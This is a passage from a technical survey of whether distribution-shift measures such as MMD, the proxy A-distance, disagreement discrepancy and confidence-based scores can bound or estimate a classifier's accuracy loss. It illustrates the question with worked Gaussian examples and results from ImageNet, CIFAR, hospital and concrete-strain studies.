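With a norm of 0.5 and an MMD of 0.2, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points in either direction. The bound uses MMD, not its square.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation uses the same $f$ for source and target, so it needs covariate shift: the chance of an error at a given $x$ must not change. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in loss in a way that makes this clear. If $f_p$ and $f_q$ are the expected losses under the source's and the target's labels, then

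$$\mathbb{E}_q f_q-\mathbb{E}_p f_p=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q f_p-\mathbb{E}_p f_p}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[f_q-f_p]}_{\text{concept shift}}.$$

MMD limits only the first part. The second part can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the MMD.

When MMD compares features, covariate shift in the raw inputs doesn't guarantee that MMD limits the loss of accuracy. Suppose a network gives nearly the same features to tumour patches and to healthy patches with a certain staining flaw. At the source hospital the flaw is rare, so 95% of the patches with those features contain tumour, and the network answers "tumour". At the new hospital the flaw is common, and only 50% of them contain tumour. The correct label for each image is the same at both hospitals, but the relation between features and labels has changed. If the total number of patches with those features stays the same,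 MMD doesn't detect the change.

The bound also assumes that $f$ lies in the kernel's function space, which is often false for a real classifier. The Gaussian kernel's space contains only very smooth functions, while a classifier's expected loss usually jumps or has a kink at the decision boundary, where its prediction changes. The space also excludes some smooth functions, such as a Gaussian-shaped bump narrower than about 0.71 bandwidths, so the bound doesn't apply when errors concentrate in such a bump.

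The standard repair is to replace $f$ with a function $g$ that is in the space and differs from $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average under both distributions. The change in loss is then at most $\lVert g\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}+2\varepsilon$. But as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $g$ has to approximate the jump in $f$ more closely, and its norm can grow very large.

The third assumption is therefore that the norm is moderate. If it is 20, an MMD of 0.05 allows a loss of 100 points, so the bound rules out nothing. Labelled source data alone cannot determine the norm, because they only show where the classifier makes errors on source inputs, and the norm also depends on how $f$ behaves in regions where only target data occur.

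### An upper limit is not a correlation

Even when every assumption holds, the bound doesn't imply that a larger MMD means a larger loss of accuracy. The one-feature example from the previous section shows why. Its source features are 0 and 1, its target features are 2 and 3, and $\sigma=1$. If we treat these points as the complete distributions, the squared MMD is 1.162, so the MMD is 1.078.

Now suppose the classifier's errors follow a kernel bump of height 0.5 centred on 2.5, in the middle of the target features. This function has norm 0.5, so the bound on the change in error is 54 points. The error rises from 9% on the source to 44% on the target. If the bump is centred on 20 instead, far from all the data, both errors are practically zero. If it is centred on 0.5, in the middle of the source features, the error falls from 44% on the source to 9% on the target. The norm, the MMD and the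 bound are the same in all three cases, but the accuracy gap is 35, 0 and −35 points.

Step 3 of the derivation gives an exact expression for the change in loss, before any inequality comes in:

$$\mathbb{E}_q f-\mathbb{E}_p f=\lVert f\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}\cdot\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $\mu_q-\mu_p$. The cosine measures how well the places where the classifier makes errors match the places where the target data have become denser. It is 0.65, 0 and −0.65 in the three cases. The bound is tight only when the cosine is 1, which means that the errors follow the shape of the witness function.

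How well MMD predicts accuracy therefore depends mostly on how much the cosine varies. For one network on many shifts, $\lVert f\rVert$ is constant, so MMD correlates well with accuracy only if the shifts point towards the network's errors to a similar degree. Increasing levels of the same blur could plausibly do this, but a mixed collection of shifts might not. Across different networks, $\lVert f\rVert$ varies too. The regression of Guillory and colleagues effectively estimates $\lVert f\rVert\cos\theta$ from its calibration shifts, so it works for a new shift only if that shift has a similar value.

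### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

A better-known bound replaces the assumption of covariate shift with an explicit term for conflicting labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider binary classifiers from some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers. They start with the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(p,q)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_p[h(x)=1]-\Pr_q[h(x)=1]\right|.$$

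This measures how differently a single classifier from $\mathcal{H}$ can label inputs from the two distributions. It is 0 if every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ outputs 1 equally often on both, and 2 if some classifier outputs 1 on all of one and none of the other. It excludes differences that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ could detect, unlike a distance based on every possible set of inputs.

Estimating it amounts to a classification task:

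1. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, and discard the original labels.
2. Train a classifier from $\mathcal{H}$ to tell the two apart.
3. Measure its error $\epsilon$ on equal numbers of source and target inputs, and compute $2(1-2\epsilon)$.

The result is usually called the proxy A-distance. A domain classifier that does no better than guessing gives 0, one with 10% error gives 1.6, and a perfect one gives 2.

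The error bound uses a related quantity, $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, in which the domain classifiers mark the inputs where two members of $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. For any two members, the rate of disagreement changes by at most half this divergence between source and target. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest sum of source and target error, and let $\lambda$ be that sum. The argument for a classifier $h$ then goes as follows:

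1. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$.
3. Their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the source error of $h$ plus the source error of $h^*$.

Combining these gives

$$\epsilon_q(h)\le\epsilon_p(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p,q)+\lambda,$$

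where $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_q$ are source and target error.

A small $\lambda$ means that one classifier could do well on both distributions. If no classifier can, a small divergence does not guarantee low error on the target distribution. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, which are missing here. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends this approach from right-or-wrong errors to other losses, using a measure called the discrepancy distance.

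*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a version of the bound with MMD in place of the divergence. It keeps $\lambda$ and requires the classifiers and their loss to have norms of at most 1 in the kernel's spaces, so the norm matters just as much even though it no longer appears in the formula. Estimating MMD from a sample also increases the bound substantially. For a Gaussian kernel, with 1,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the sampling terms alone add about 0.21.

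Sampling is a much bigger problem for the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. They tested their ideas using a linear classifier with 1,600 word features, which sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each type of product, the sampling term in their bound is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They check whether the bound has roughly the right shape and don't treat it as a numerical estimate.

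The theory did well in that looser sense. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of other products and tested them on clothing reviews. Sources further from clothing by the proxy A-distance gave higher error. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only a few sources and one target. The task was also favourable, because words such as "great" and "waste" mean much the same for books and for kitchenware, so one classifier can work for all products and $\lambda$ is small. In addition, the trained domain classifier gives a lower estimate of the divergence, while the guarantee requires an upper one.

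### A reversal with two Gaussian classes

Consider two equally likely classes in the plane. Each is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, with the left class centred at $(x,y)=(-2,0)$ and the right class at $(2,0)$. The classifier predicts "right" when $x>0$. Each class has 97.7% of its points on the correct side, so source accuracy is 97.7%.

Shifting all the data up by 2 leaves accuracy at 97.7%, because the classifier does not use height. Shifting all the data to the right by 2 centers the left class at $x=0$, on the boundary, so half of its points are misclassified. The right class moves to $x=4$, where almost all of its points are classified correctly. Accuracy falls to about 75%.

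Computing the squared MMD at $\sigma=1$ requires only the average similarity between the points of two such clouds, which is $\tfrac13e^{-r^2/6}$ when their centres are a distance $r$ apart.

- Within the source, half of the pairs come from the same cloud and half from clouds 4 apart, which gives an average similarity of 0.1782. Moving all the data together doesn't change this, so the within-target average is the same.
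- After the upward shift, each target cloud is 2 away from its old position and $\sqrt{20}$ from the other source cloud. The average similarity between source and target is 0.0915, and the squared MMD is 2 × (0.1782 − 0.0915) = 0.173.
- After the shift to the right, the target's left cloud is 2 away from both source clouds, while its right cloud is 2 away from one and 6 from the other. The average is 0.1286, and the squared MMD is only 0.099.

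The harmless shift therefore has the larger MMD. The sideways shift has a smaller MMD because it moves the left class into the space between the two source classes, where its points are fairly similar to both classes but easily misclassified.

A different bandwidth doesn't help. With any Gaussian kernel, the upward shift has a larger squared MMD than the sideways one, by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2s}\,e^{-2/s}\left(1-e^{-8/s}\right)^2,\qquad s=\sigma^2+2,$$

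which is always positive. A linear kernel compares only the means and gives both shifts the same MMD. The proxy A-distance has the same trouble. The best linear domain classifier has an error of 16% for the upward shift and 33% for the sideways one, giving distances of 1.37 and 0.68. The missing information is in $\lambda$, which is 0.05 for the upward shift and 0.16 for the sideways one if $\mathcal{H}$ contains all linear classifiers.

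The upward shift is a pure covariate shift, but the sideways one is not, because the labels move with the points. A point at $x=1$ almost certainly belongs to the right class before the shift and to the left class afterwards. If the inputs moved in the same way but the relation between position and label did not change, accuracy would fall only to about 93.6%. So of the 23 points lost, about 4 come from covariate shift and 19 from concept shift. The reversal would remain without the concept shift, because the sideways shift would still lower accuracy by about 4 points, while the upward shift has a larger MMD and does not lower accuracy.

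Pure concept shift is a simpler and more extreme case. If every label is swapped and the inputs stay the same, the true MMD is zero, as it was for the pathologists with different criteria, and so is the proxy A-distance. Yet accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3%. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but any classifier's source and target errors now add up to 1, so $\lambda=1$ and the bound allows an error of 100%. No choice of features, kernel or sample size would let the MMD detect this change.

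### Disagreement discrepancy

More can be done about the other failures. MMD responded to the upward shift because its function space includes functions that vary with height, even though the classifier's errors do not depend on height. One remedy is to compare the two distributions only through functions related to this classifier.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do this with a second classifier, which they call a critic. For the original classifier $h$ and a critic $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is their rate of disagreement on the target minus their rate of disagreement on the source:

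$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_q(h,h')-\epsilon_p(h,h').$$

If the true labelling rule $y^*$ is the same for both distributions, the target error of $h$ equals its source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. We don't know $y^*$ on the target, but if some critic has a discrepancy at least as large as that of $y^*$, using the critic in its place gives an upper bound on the target error. The method therefore trains a linear critic to agree with $h$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, then measures the discrepancy on separate data. The method needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

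The critic also works as a domain classifier that guesses "target" whenever $h$ and $h'$ disagree, with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$. $\Delta$ is closely related to the older divergence, but $h$ is now fixed, so the bound no longer has to cover every pair of classifiers in the class.

Rosenfeld and Garg usually give the critic only the logits, the scores from which the network picks its answer. In the two-class example, the score is in effect the coordinate $x$. The table shows the results of comparing only that coordinate and adds a shift that moves the classes apart, to $x=-4$ and $x=4$.

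| Change | Accuracy | Squared MMD in the plane | Squared MMD of the score | Largest disagreement discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data up by 2 | 97.7% | 0.173 | 0 | 0 |
| All data right by 2 | 75.0% | 0.099 | 0.172 | 0.25 |
| Classes move apart | over 99.9% | 0.173 | 0.300 | 0.34 |
| All labels swapped | 2.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing scores puts the first two shifts in the right order. For the shift to the right, the best critic always answers "left". It disagrees with $h$ on 75% of the target and 50% of the source, a discrepancy of 25 points. Adding the source error gives a limit of 27% on the target error, which is actually 25%. (The guarantee doesn't cover this shift, because the labelling rule changed, so the bound is right here partly by luck.)

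The third row shows that disagreement discrepancy also gives only an upper limit on error. When the classes move apart, the classifier becomes nearly perfect, but the bound still allows 36% error. In the last row the bound is wrong, because it limits the error to 2.3% when the true figure is 97.7%.

The guarantee of Rosenfeld and Garg thus requires that the labelling rule stays the same and that the critic is at least as unfavourable to $h$ as the true labels are. Under these conditions, the bound plus a sampling term holds with a probability the user chooses. The sampling term is about 11 percentage points for 1,000 source inputs, 1,000 target inputs and 99% confidence. The second condition is reasonable because the critic is trained to be unfavourable to $h$, while the true labels are not chosen with any particular classifier in mind.

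The tests of the bound covered 11 image benchmarks, including the tumour patches from several hospitals. Excluding networks trained to hide the difference between source and target, the version that used logits gave a valid limit in 98.9% of cases and was off by 14.9 points on average. The version that used all the features was valid every time but was off by 28.1 points. A competing method, which counts the target inputs on which the network's confidence is below a threshold set on source data, was off by only 6.7 points, but it predicted an error at least as high as the true one in just 29% of cases. The disagreement bound therefore estimates accuracy less closely than the competing method but is much less likely to understate the error.

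It is weakest on networks trained to make source and target features look alike, which is also the aim of training a network to reduce MMD. Such training removes the differences a critic would need. On these networks, the logit version was valid in 75% of cases.

Rosenfeld and Garg also used target labels to check whether the critic met the condition. Among shifts with at least 500 test inputs, they could show with near certainty that the condition held for 56% when the critic used all the features and for 26% when it used logits. The results for the remaining shifts were inconclusive, and they could not show that the condition failed for any of them. This is unusually good support for an assumption of this kind, but the check can't be run on a new shift without target labels.

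The worst critic is hard to find because disagreement is all or nothing, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that optimising the substitute used by Rosenfeld and Garg can miss the true maximum, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. The measured discrepancy is then too small, and the limit on the loss of accuracy may be too low. Optimising their replacement gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

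Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, address the opposite error. Where source and target inputs overlap, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the classifier, and may end up disagreeing more than it should. They reduce the weight of target inputs that a domain classifier finds hard to distinguish from source inputs. On several real datasets, this gave tighter bounds that still held reliably. The method also assumes that, in the overlap, the classifier is wrong no more often on the target than on the source. They also show that if the labelling rules differ, $\lambda$ returns to the bound, which then requires target labels again.

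### Average loss within subgroups

Singh and colleagues tie the comparison to errors more directly, by using the classifier's own loss. Their framework, SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT), looks for a subgroup of inputs in which the average loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. For covariate shift, the quantity of interest is

$$\sup_A\;\big(\mathbb{E}_q[f_p(x)\mid x\in A]-\mathbb{E}_p[f_p(x)\mid x\in A]\big),$$

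where $A$ ranges over all subgroups above a minimum size. A second test does the same for concept shift, with the average of $f_q-f_p$ within $A$ under the target.

Singh and colleagues call this a maximum conditional mean discrepancy. Like MMD, it takes the largest difference in a mean over a family of functions, but each function is the loss restricted to one subgroup, and the difference is divided by the subgroup's size. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients in both hospitals and its error rises from 10% to 50%. The division makes the difference 40 percentage points instead of 2, which would be easy to overlook. Because the difference keeps its sign, a shift that only improves performance doesn't count as harm.

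The covariate test reweights source losses, so it needs labelled source data and an estimate of how common each kind of input is in the target relative to the source, but no target labels. The concept-shift test does need target labels. As the samples grow, and provided the fitted models are good enough, both tests keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level and detect a real problem with a probability that approaches 1. Both give a yes-or-no result rather than an estimate of target accuracy.

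In simulations with 8,000 points from each distribution and ten input variables, the researchers changed the data only in a subgroup with extreme values of one variable. When the inputs shifted, SHIFT detected the problem in 94% of runs and an MMD test in 46%. When only the relation between labels and inputs changed (concept shift), SHIFT detected it in 56% of runs and MMD in 6%. The tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so MMD did about as well as chance on concept shift.

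But conditioning on a subgroup can bring back the problem of irrelevant variables. In the two-class example, a subgroup might consist of high points near the boundary and low points far from it. If all the data move up, more of the subgroup's members are high points near the boundary, so its average loss rises even though the classifier is as reliable as before at every $x$. Singh and colleagues deal with this by removing variables uncorrelated with the loss before running the covariate test.

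They also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Moving the model from an academic hospital to one serving a different population lowered its accuracy by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup covering 42% of the new patients. The second stage of SHIFT, which looks for the variables responsible, identified the number of emergency visits. The two hospitals had extracted that number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the covariate test no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup.

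## One trained model on many shifted test sets

The bounds limit how much accuracy a network can lose, but they don't estimate the actual loss. Guillory and colleagues estimate it with a regression that uses labeled, shifted datasets to learn how the accuracy gap depends on MMD. With a single network, all the distances are measured in the same feature space, so MMD should be more likely to predict the loss well than when the networks also vary.

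### From a distance to an accuracy estimate

Suppose calibration set $i$ has MMD $m_i$ and accuracy gap $g_i$, with means $\bar m$ and $\bar g$. The analyst fits the line $\hat g = a + b\,m$ by least squares, which gives

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2},\qquad a=\bar g-b\,\bar m.$$

For a new unlabelled set with MMD $m$, the estimated target accuracy is the source accuracy minus $a+b\,m$.

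Few organisations have labelled data from many different places. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made their own calibration sets by distorting labelled images in ways that leave the correct label unchanged. A hospital could do the same by blurring its own annotated slides. Suppose its classifier has a source accuracy of 93%, and three strengths of blur give MMDs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and accuracy gaps of 4, 10 and 16 points. The fitted line has a slope of 60 points per unit of MMD and an intercept of −2. If a new hospital's slides are at an MMD of 0.25, the line predicts a gap of 13 points, so the estimated accuracy is 80%.

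That estimate is right only if accuracy drops as much per unit of MMD on the new slides as it does under blur, which means that $\cos\theta$ from the previous section must be about the same for both.

Deng and Zheng mention MMD as an option but used the Fréchet distance, which compares only the means and covariances of the features:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_p-\mu_q\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_q)^{1/2}\right).$$

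Here $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ are the mean feature vectors of source and target (not the kernel embeddings), $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_q$ are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared MMD with a linear kernel. The second is zero when the covariances match. The Fréchet distance has no bandwidth to choose, but it misses any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

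Fréchet distance had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy for both a digit classifier trained on MNIST and a classifier for 12 everyday objects trained on the COCO photograph collection. Each classifier was tested on well over a thousand synthetic test sets, made by replacing the image backgrounds and applying three random transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness.

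The fitted lines were less reliable on real datasets:

| Real test set | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 83.2% | 88.8% |

Caltech's images show one prominent object against a plain background, so they are easy to classify but very different from COCO's cluttered scenes. The distance is therefore large, and the line predicts an accuracy loss that doesn't occur. More calibration data of the same kind would probably not have fixed this, since the line was already stable with 50 synthetic sets. More detail about each dataset did help. A small neural network estimated Caltech accuracy at 89.4% when it received the means and a summary of the covariances as well as the distance. Deng and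 Zheng suggest that it had learned from synthetic sets with plain backgrounds, which were also far from COCO but easy to classify.

### ImageNet networks and natural shifts

Guillory and colleagues ran the best-known test of MMD itself in 2021. They used 12 networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from the old AlexNet to large residual networks and including three trained on deliberately distorted images. For each network, they fitted a line relating MMD to accuracy loss on 11 types of synthetic corruption from ImageNet-C, including noise, fog and JPEG compression. They then estimated accuracy on six natural shifts, which come from how people collected the data. Three were versions of the new ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues. The others consisted of video frames, sketches, and renditions such as paintings. Where a test set had only some of ImageNet's classes, they restricted the source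 data to those classes so that missing classes would not inflate the distance.

They compared the distances with two scores based on the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Average confidence is the mean of this over the target inputs, used directly as the accuracy estimate. If a network is perfectly calibrated on the target, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, this estimate is exact. Most networks are overconfident, particularly on shifted data. The difference of confidences reduces this problem by comparing the network with itself:

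$$\mathrm{DoC}=\text{average confidence on source}-\text{average confidence on target}.$$

Guillory and colleagues used the same regression to predict accuracy loss from the difference of confidences (DoC) as from the distances. Even when a network is overconfident, the drop in its confidence may be roughly proportional to the drop in its accuracy, and the regression can correct for the ratio between them.

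In the two-class example from the previous section, moving all the data to the right by 2 lowers the average confidence of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on the source from 97.7% to 93.6%, so DoC is 4 points. This is exactly the part of the 23-point accuracy loss due to covariate shift, and DoC misses the rest. MMD rises both when all the data move up and when the classes move apart. DoC is zero in the first case, as it should be, and negative in the second, because the classifier becomes more confident and more accurate.

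The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the 12 networks. The middle column covers eight more types of corruption, mostly blurs, that were not used in the calibration.

| Method | Six natural shifts | Held-out corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss | 23.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| MMD | 10.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
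| Fréchet distance | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Proxy A-distance | 33.5 | 5.2 | 110.9 |
| DoC | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

Guillory and colleagues conclude that MMD and the other common distances fail to give reliable estimates under distribution shift. For natural shifts, that is a fair conclusion if MMD is compared with DoC, which had half the error. But MMD still removed more than half of the error that comes from assuming no loss, and its uncertainty interval overlapped considerably with that of average confidence. (They also give a figure of 8.7 for average confidence on natural shifts, which would slightly widen the difference between it and MMD.) Average confidence is still the better choice because it was at least as good as MMD and needs no calibration sets, source features or regression.

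The MMD tested here was the distance between the mean source features and the mean target features, which amounts to a linear kernel. The result is therefore weak evidence about the Gaussian kernel, which responds to many other differences. Indirect evidence suggests that a richer comparison would not have helped much, because the Fréchet distance, which also compares covariances, did slightly worse than MMD on the natural shifts. The confidence scores still outperformed the distances when a small neural network replaced the straight-line fit, so that fit was not the main problem either.

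The results were quite different on held-out corruptions. MMD's error was 4.9 points, compared with 7.6 for average confidence, and the Fréchet distance did as well as DoC. Testing only on corruptions would have suggested that distances work well.

The reverse experiment gives some evidence that the distances carry information about more than corruptions. When the researchers fitted the lines on the six natural shifts and tested them on the blur-heavy group of corruptions, the error was 6.0 points for MMD, 4.5 for the Fréchet distance and 9.6 for DoC. On the other group of corruptions, it was 8.3 for MMD, 5.6 for the Fréchet distance and 7.0 for DoC. So the choice of calibration shifts can change which method looks best. It isn't clear why the distances transferred better in this direction. Chance may have played a part, because there are only six natural datasets, three of them versions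 of the same collection, and each line therefore depends heavily on a few points.

When Guillory and colleagues plotted the accuracy gap against MMD for all the networks together, MMD looked uninformative, as did the Fréchet distance. The correlations were considerably higher for a single network, a ResNet-18. Differences between the networks' feature spaces would produce this pattern. Correlations pooled across networks can therefore be misleading, which is a good reason to fit one line per network.

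Across all the networks, scores based on domain classifiers, such as the proxy A-distance, correlated with the accuracy gap on natural shifts better than any other scores except the confidence scores. Yet they gave the worst estimates of the gap, because the line used to convert scores into estimates was fitted to corruptions rather than natural shifts. For the proxy A-distance, the estimates were so far off that assuming no accuracy loss would have been more accurate.

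DoC's predictions were worst on sketches and renditions, many of which are not photographs, although its error there was still roughly half that of average confidence. It gave no improvement for the network whose training combined two kinds of image distortion. Guillory and colleagues suggest that corruptions are poorly suited to calibrating DoC for a network trained to resist them, because such a network loses little accuracy on corruptions but may lose much more on other shifts. DoC was also less accurate than average confidence on two of the eight held-out corruptions, both blurs.

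### ImageNet-A

The worst failure, shown in the last column of the table, was on ImageNet-A, whose creators selected photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. The 12 networks lost 86.5 points on average, and MMD's estimates were off by 73.8. If the lines underestimated the loss for every network, they predicted an average loss of about 13 points.

Comparing features works especially badly when test images are selected because a classifier gets them wrong. Suppose a network gives roughly the same features to a group of photographs, of which 90% are dogs and 10% are other animals that it mistakes for dogs. If only the mistakes go into the test set, the features hardly change, but accuracy on the group drops from 90% to zero. This is concept shift in the feature space, as with the staining flaw in the previous section. The effect was weaker for some networks in the study because they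 were not the one used to select the images, but different networks tend to make similar mistakes.

Calibrating on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced DoC's error on ImageNet-A from 38.9 to 29.2 points, but reduced MMD's only from 73.8 to 72.4. The proxy A-distance, calibrated on corruptions, was off by 110.9 points, which is only possible if some of its estimated accuracies were below 0% or above 100%. Linear regression can produce such values, and an analyst who sees one at least knows that the new dataset lies outside the range where the fitted line makes sense, whereas MMD's estimates gave no comparable warning.

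### Equal distances, unequal accuracies

Distances can also mislead among corruptions alone. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and tested it on corrupted versions of the test images. Between two of these test sets, MMD rose only from 87.63 to 88.35, while accuracy fell from 66.53% to 47.73%. Any reasonably smooth function of MMD gives these two sets nearly the same estimate, so it has to be wrong by at least about 9 points on one of them. (With a Gaussian kernel the squared MMD cannot exceed 2, so values near 88 must come from a different kernel or scale.)

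The pair proves that MMD does not determine accuracy, even for one network and one family of shifts. It doesn't show how common such pairs are, because the researchers picked it from dozens of test sets as a counterexample. They found a similar pair for the Fréchet distance, which rose from 223.36 to 224.04 while accuracy fell from 61.06% to 46.99%. Yet across all 95 corrupted test sets, with the same type of network, the Fréchet distance ranked the test sets by error very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.964 and an R² of 0.858.

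MMD may well have done about as well, but Xie and colleagues test only the Fréchet distance in their main table. The paper is therefore good evidence that a model's accuracy can differ greatly between two shifts with the same MMD, but weak evidence about MMD's overall correlation with accuracy. In the scatter plots, the Fréchet distance fitted worst on test sets with high error.

Their own method, the Dispersion Score, does not measure shift at all. It uses only the target features and the network's predictions:

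1. Group the target inputs by predicted class.
2. Compute the mean feature vector $\tilde\mu_j$ of each group and the mean $\bar\mu$ of all the inputs.
3. Combine the squared distances from the group means to the overall mean, giving more weight to larger groups.

With $k$ classes and $m_j$ inputs in group $j$, the score is

$$S=\log\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j\,\lVert\bar\mu-\tilde\mu_j\rVert^2\right).$$

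A high score means that the predicted classes lie far apart. The idea is that corruption pushes inputs towards the decision boundaries, which both draws the classes together and causes errors. Because the $m_j$ are counts, a larger test set gets a higher score, so the test sets should be the same size.

The two-class example shows how this quantity differs from a distance. The last column gives the weighted average of the squared distances in the plane, before taking the logarithm.

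| Change | Accuracy | Fréchet distance | Spread of predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0 | 4.07 |
| All data up by 2 | 97.7% | 4 | 4.07 |
| All data right by 2 | 75.0% | 4 | 2.61 |
| Classes move apart | over 99.9% | 3.56 | 16.0 |
| All labels swapped | 2.3% | 0 | 4.07 |

The Fréchet distance is the same for the harmless upward shift and the harmful sideways shift. The spread orders the first four rows correctly and rises when the classifier improves. It does not detect the swapped labels, and neither does any other method that works without target labels.

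For the ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10, the Dispersion Score had an R² of 0.987. Its average R² over three networks on CIFAR-10 was 0.972, compared with 0.916 for average confidence and 0.874 for the Fréchet distance. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the averages were 0.970 for the Dispersion Score, 0.847 for the Fréchet distance and 0.727 for average confidence.

Xie and colleagues also found that how tightly each predicted class clusters had almost no relation to error. Weighting the groups by size helped a lot when some classes were much more common than others. For a ResNet-18 on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data, R² was 0.959 with the weights and 0.675 without them. The score also worked with as few as 50 target images, a sample size at which estimates of MMD are noisy.

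These results all come from synthetic corruptions, where Guillory and colleagues found that most methods work. We can't infer from an R² near 0.97 on corruptions how well the fitted line would estimate accuracy on sketches or at a new hospital.

### Strain fields in concrete

The most favourable recent result for MMD comes from engineering. In *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how strain spreads through a small block of concrete, given a three-dimensional map of the stones in the cement. The networks replace a slower physical simulation. Because this is regression, the outcome is error instead of accuracy, measured as the mean absolute error of the predicted strain as a percentage of the strain applied to the whole block.

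Stones filled either 20% or 40% of each block's volume and were either compact or elongated, which gave four types of block. The researchers trained one network on each type, stopped training when the error reached about 1%, and tested each network on 32 validation blocks of every type. They computed MMD at one internal layer, with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth fixed from the training features, and expressed it relative to a baseline from held-out blocks of the training type.

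| Training type | Correlation between MMD and error |
|---|---|
| 20% stones, compact | 0.98 |
| 20% stones, elongated | 0.99 |
| 40% stones, compact | 0.88 |
| 40% stones, elongated | 0.86 |

All four correlations have the expected sign. Fourel and colleagues describe them as consistently high and positive, and recommend MMD as an indicator of how much to trust a prediction.

However, each coefficient is based on only four points, one for each type of block, including the type the network was trained on. If the data are normally distributed and there is no real relation, the Pearson correlation of four points is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A value of 0.86 or more would then occur 7% of the time, and a value of 0.98 or more 1% of the time. The four coefficients support one another to some extent, but they are not independent because they share the same validation blocks.

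The points also fall into two groups, because changing the volume of stones raised MMD far more than changing their shape. For the two networks trained on 20% stones, changing the volume also raised the error to between 3.07% and 4.43%. The correlations for these networks therefore mostly show that MMD and error are both low at one volume and high at the other. They suggest that MMD is useful for detecting concrete with the wrong volume of stones, but provide little evidence about whether it could distinguish a moderate increase in error from a large one.

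The networks trained on 40% stones are more informative because a large shift did them little harm. On blocks with 20% stones, MMD was again much higher, but the error stayed below 1.5%. The correlations are still 0.88 and 0.86, since a correlation doesn't depend on how steep the line is. An engineer who treated a high MMD as a sign of a bad prediction would have rejected predictions nearly as good as those on familiar blocks. Fourel and colleagues acknowledge that MMD does not fully explain why these two networks performed so well. Their results support a correlation between MMD and error, but they did not test whether MMD can estimate the error on a type of block left out of the fit.

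### Shifts of one kind

MMD and related distances have done best when the shifts closely resembled one another, as they did among the blocks of concrete and among ImageNet-C's corruptions. These distances may therefore work mainly by measuring how severe one kind of shift is.

Friedman and Chowers (2024) provide a particularly clean example in *Control+Shift*, though they use a different distance. They used an image generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a realistic picture of a given class. Training and test images came from different regions of the vector space, and the overlap between the regions controlled the severity of the shift. They created three types of shift by moving the region, widening it, or allowing longer vectors. They treat all three as covariate shift because they chose the class before generating each image. The images look much alike to a person even when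 accuracy drops sharply.

Instead of MMD, they measured the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{x\in D_q}\min_{x'\in D_p}d(x,x'),$$

where $D_q$ contains the $M$ test images and $D_p$ the training images. On the images modelled on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy was mostly a linear function of this distance. That is surprising for a distance between images, since two photographs can differ in almost every pixel and still show the same object.

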